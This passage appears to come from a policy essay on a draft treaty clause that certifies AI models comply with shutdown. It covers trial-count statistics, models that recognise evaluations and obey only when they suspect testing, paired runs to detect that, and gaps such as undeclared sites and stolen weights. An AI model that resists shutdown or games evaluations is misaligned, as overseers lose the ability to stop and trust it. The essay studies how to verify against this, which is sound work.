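The 95 per cent confidence level also leaves a chance of error. A model that interferes in exactly 1 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If its developer could repeat the test and submit the best result, it would have a slightly better than even chance of getting a clean result within fourteen attempts. The laboratory must therefore fix the number of trials beforehand and report every run. After one failure in 300 trials, the upper bound on the interference rate rises to about 1.6 per cent. With one failure, the laboratory would have needed 473 trials to show a rate below 1 per cent.

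A government may also want more than 95 per cent confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose the confidence level. At 99 per cent, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes roughly 460 clean trials.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* notes for age and gender. If only 30 of the 300 shutdown trials interrupt an agent in the middle of a long task, the bound for that situation is about 10 per cent, although the overall figure is 1 per cent. A model may be most likely to continue when it is interrupted during a long task, so the certificate should give a figure for each kind of situation.

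### When 3/*n* is the wrong number

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Running one prompt 300 times shows how the model responds to that prompt, but little about how it will respond in other situations. Anthropic's ten rounds of monitoring against the same 40 simulated attacks, for example, provided at most 40 independent pieces of evidence. The draft therefore requires 300 different situations, which will take far more work to write than to run. Because of that work, I did not put 3,000 in the clause, though a government worried about a very capable model might.

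A more serious problem is that the model may recognise the trials. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time. Those weren't shutdown trials, but suppose a model recognises shutdown trials at the same rate and always obeys in the ones it recognises, because it expects to be watched. Only about 60 of the 300 trials then show what it does when it suspects nothing, so the bound rises to 3/60, or 5 per cent. Getting it back to 1 per cent would take about 1,500 trials. If the model recognises every trial, no number of trials can establish the bound.

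The laboratory can't simply discard the trials in which the model mentions a test. According to IAPS, Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was aware of being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, so most of the trials that the model recognised as tests would look like ordinary ones.

The draft's paired runs are meant to show whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the model interferes in five situations, each time only in the version without signs of a test. If the signs made no difference, the chance of all five occurring in that version would be 1 in 32 (about 3 per cent). An authority should suspect that the model treats tests differently, and should refuse the certificate whether or not that suspicion is right. Finding no difference between the versions would be weaker evidence, since a clever model might recognise both as tests.

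Even if a model doesn't recognize a trial, the trial may differ from ordinary use in ways that nobody thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. A short shutdown trial could easily miss a problem that appears only after an agent has worked on something for two days.

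*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, suggests that when a study reports no harmful events, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers checked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. An authority could put the same questions to an AI laboratory. It could then compare the answers with the logs of real stops, which come from the situations the certificate is supposed to cover. Most real stops are routine, such as a user cancelling a task, so they too reveal little about a model with a strong reason to continue.

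### What the clause cannot reach

The drill covers sites 1, 2 and 3. If the developer also runs the model at an undeclared site, the drill can succeed while the model keeps running there. Such a site may be hard to find. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the places that could train one.

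*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates chip-shipment tracking and periodic inspections of data centres as ready to use, but says the technology for chips to report their own location lacks even a working prototype. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. That is encouraging for the three declared sites, but inspectors would first need evidence leading them to the undeclared ones.

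Copied weights are a harder case because a thief has no certificate to lose or duty officer to call. Measures that would make a stolen model useless, such as tying it to particular hardware, are at an early stage, according to *Technical Requirements*. The clause could require the developer to report a theft within a day, but by then the copy may be running anywhere.

A copy can also leave the developer's control legally. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, a developer licenses a model to a smaller company, which adapts it and runs it on rented computers. The developer can't stop the adapted agent because it controls neither the agent nor the machines. An agreement could close part of this gap by requiring every licensee to become an operator with its own listed sites and drills. That requirement could not cover weights already published for anyone to download.

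The agreement doesn't bind countries that haven't joined it. Members could refuse to let uncertified models serve their hospitals and banks, which would give foreign developers a commercial reason to submit to testing. But an AI agent in a non-member country could still attack those hospitals over the internet. National law doesn't fill this gap either. H.R. 9917, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would authorise investigations abroad only where applicable law allows them, so American inspectors would usually need the host country's permission.

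A member may also stop cooperating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a procedure may not directly detect a violation if the violator refuses to take part. The draft makes a refused inspection grounds for suspending the certificate, so that an operator gains nothing by keeping inspectors out. This works against a company, but much less well against a government.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, which had detailed technical requirements and sophisticated verification, as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI. Before a successor treaty expired, Russia suspended its participation, accusing the United States of breaking the rules. If country B did the same, country A could still stop sites 1 and 2, but site 3 could keep serving the model, and no foreign inspector would have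 a right to test its switch.
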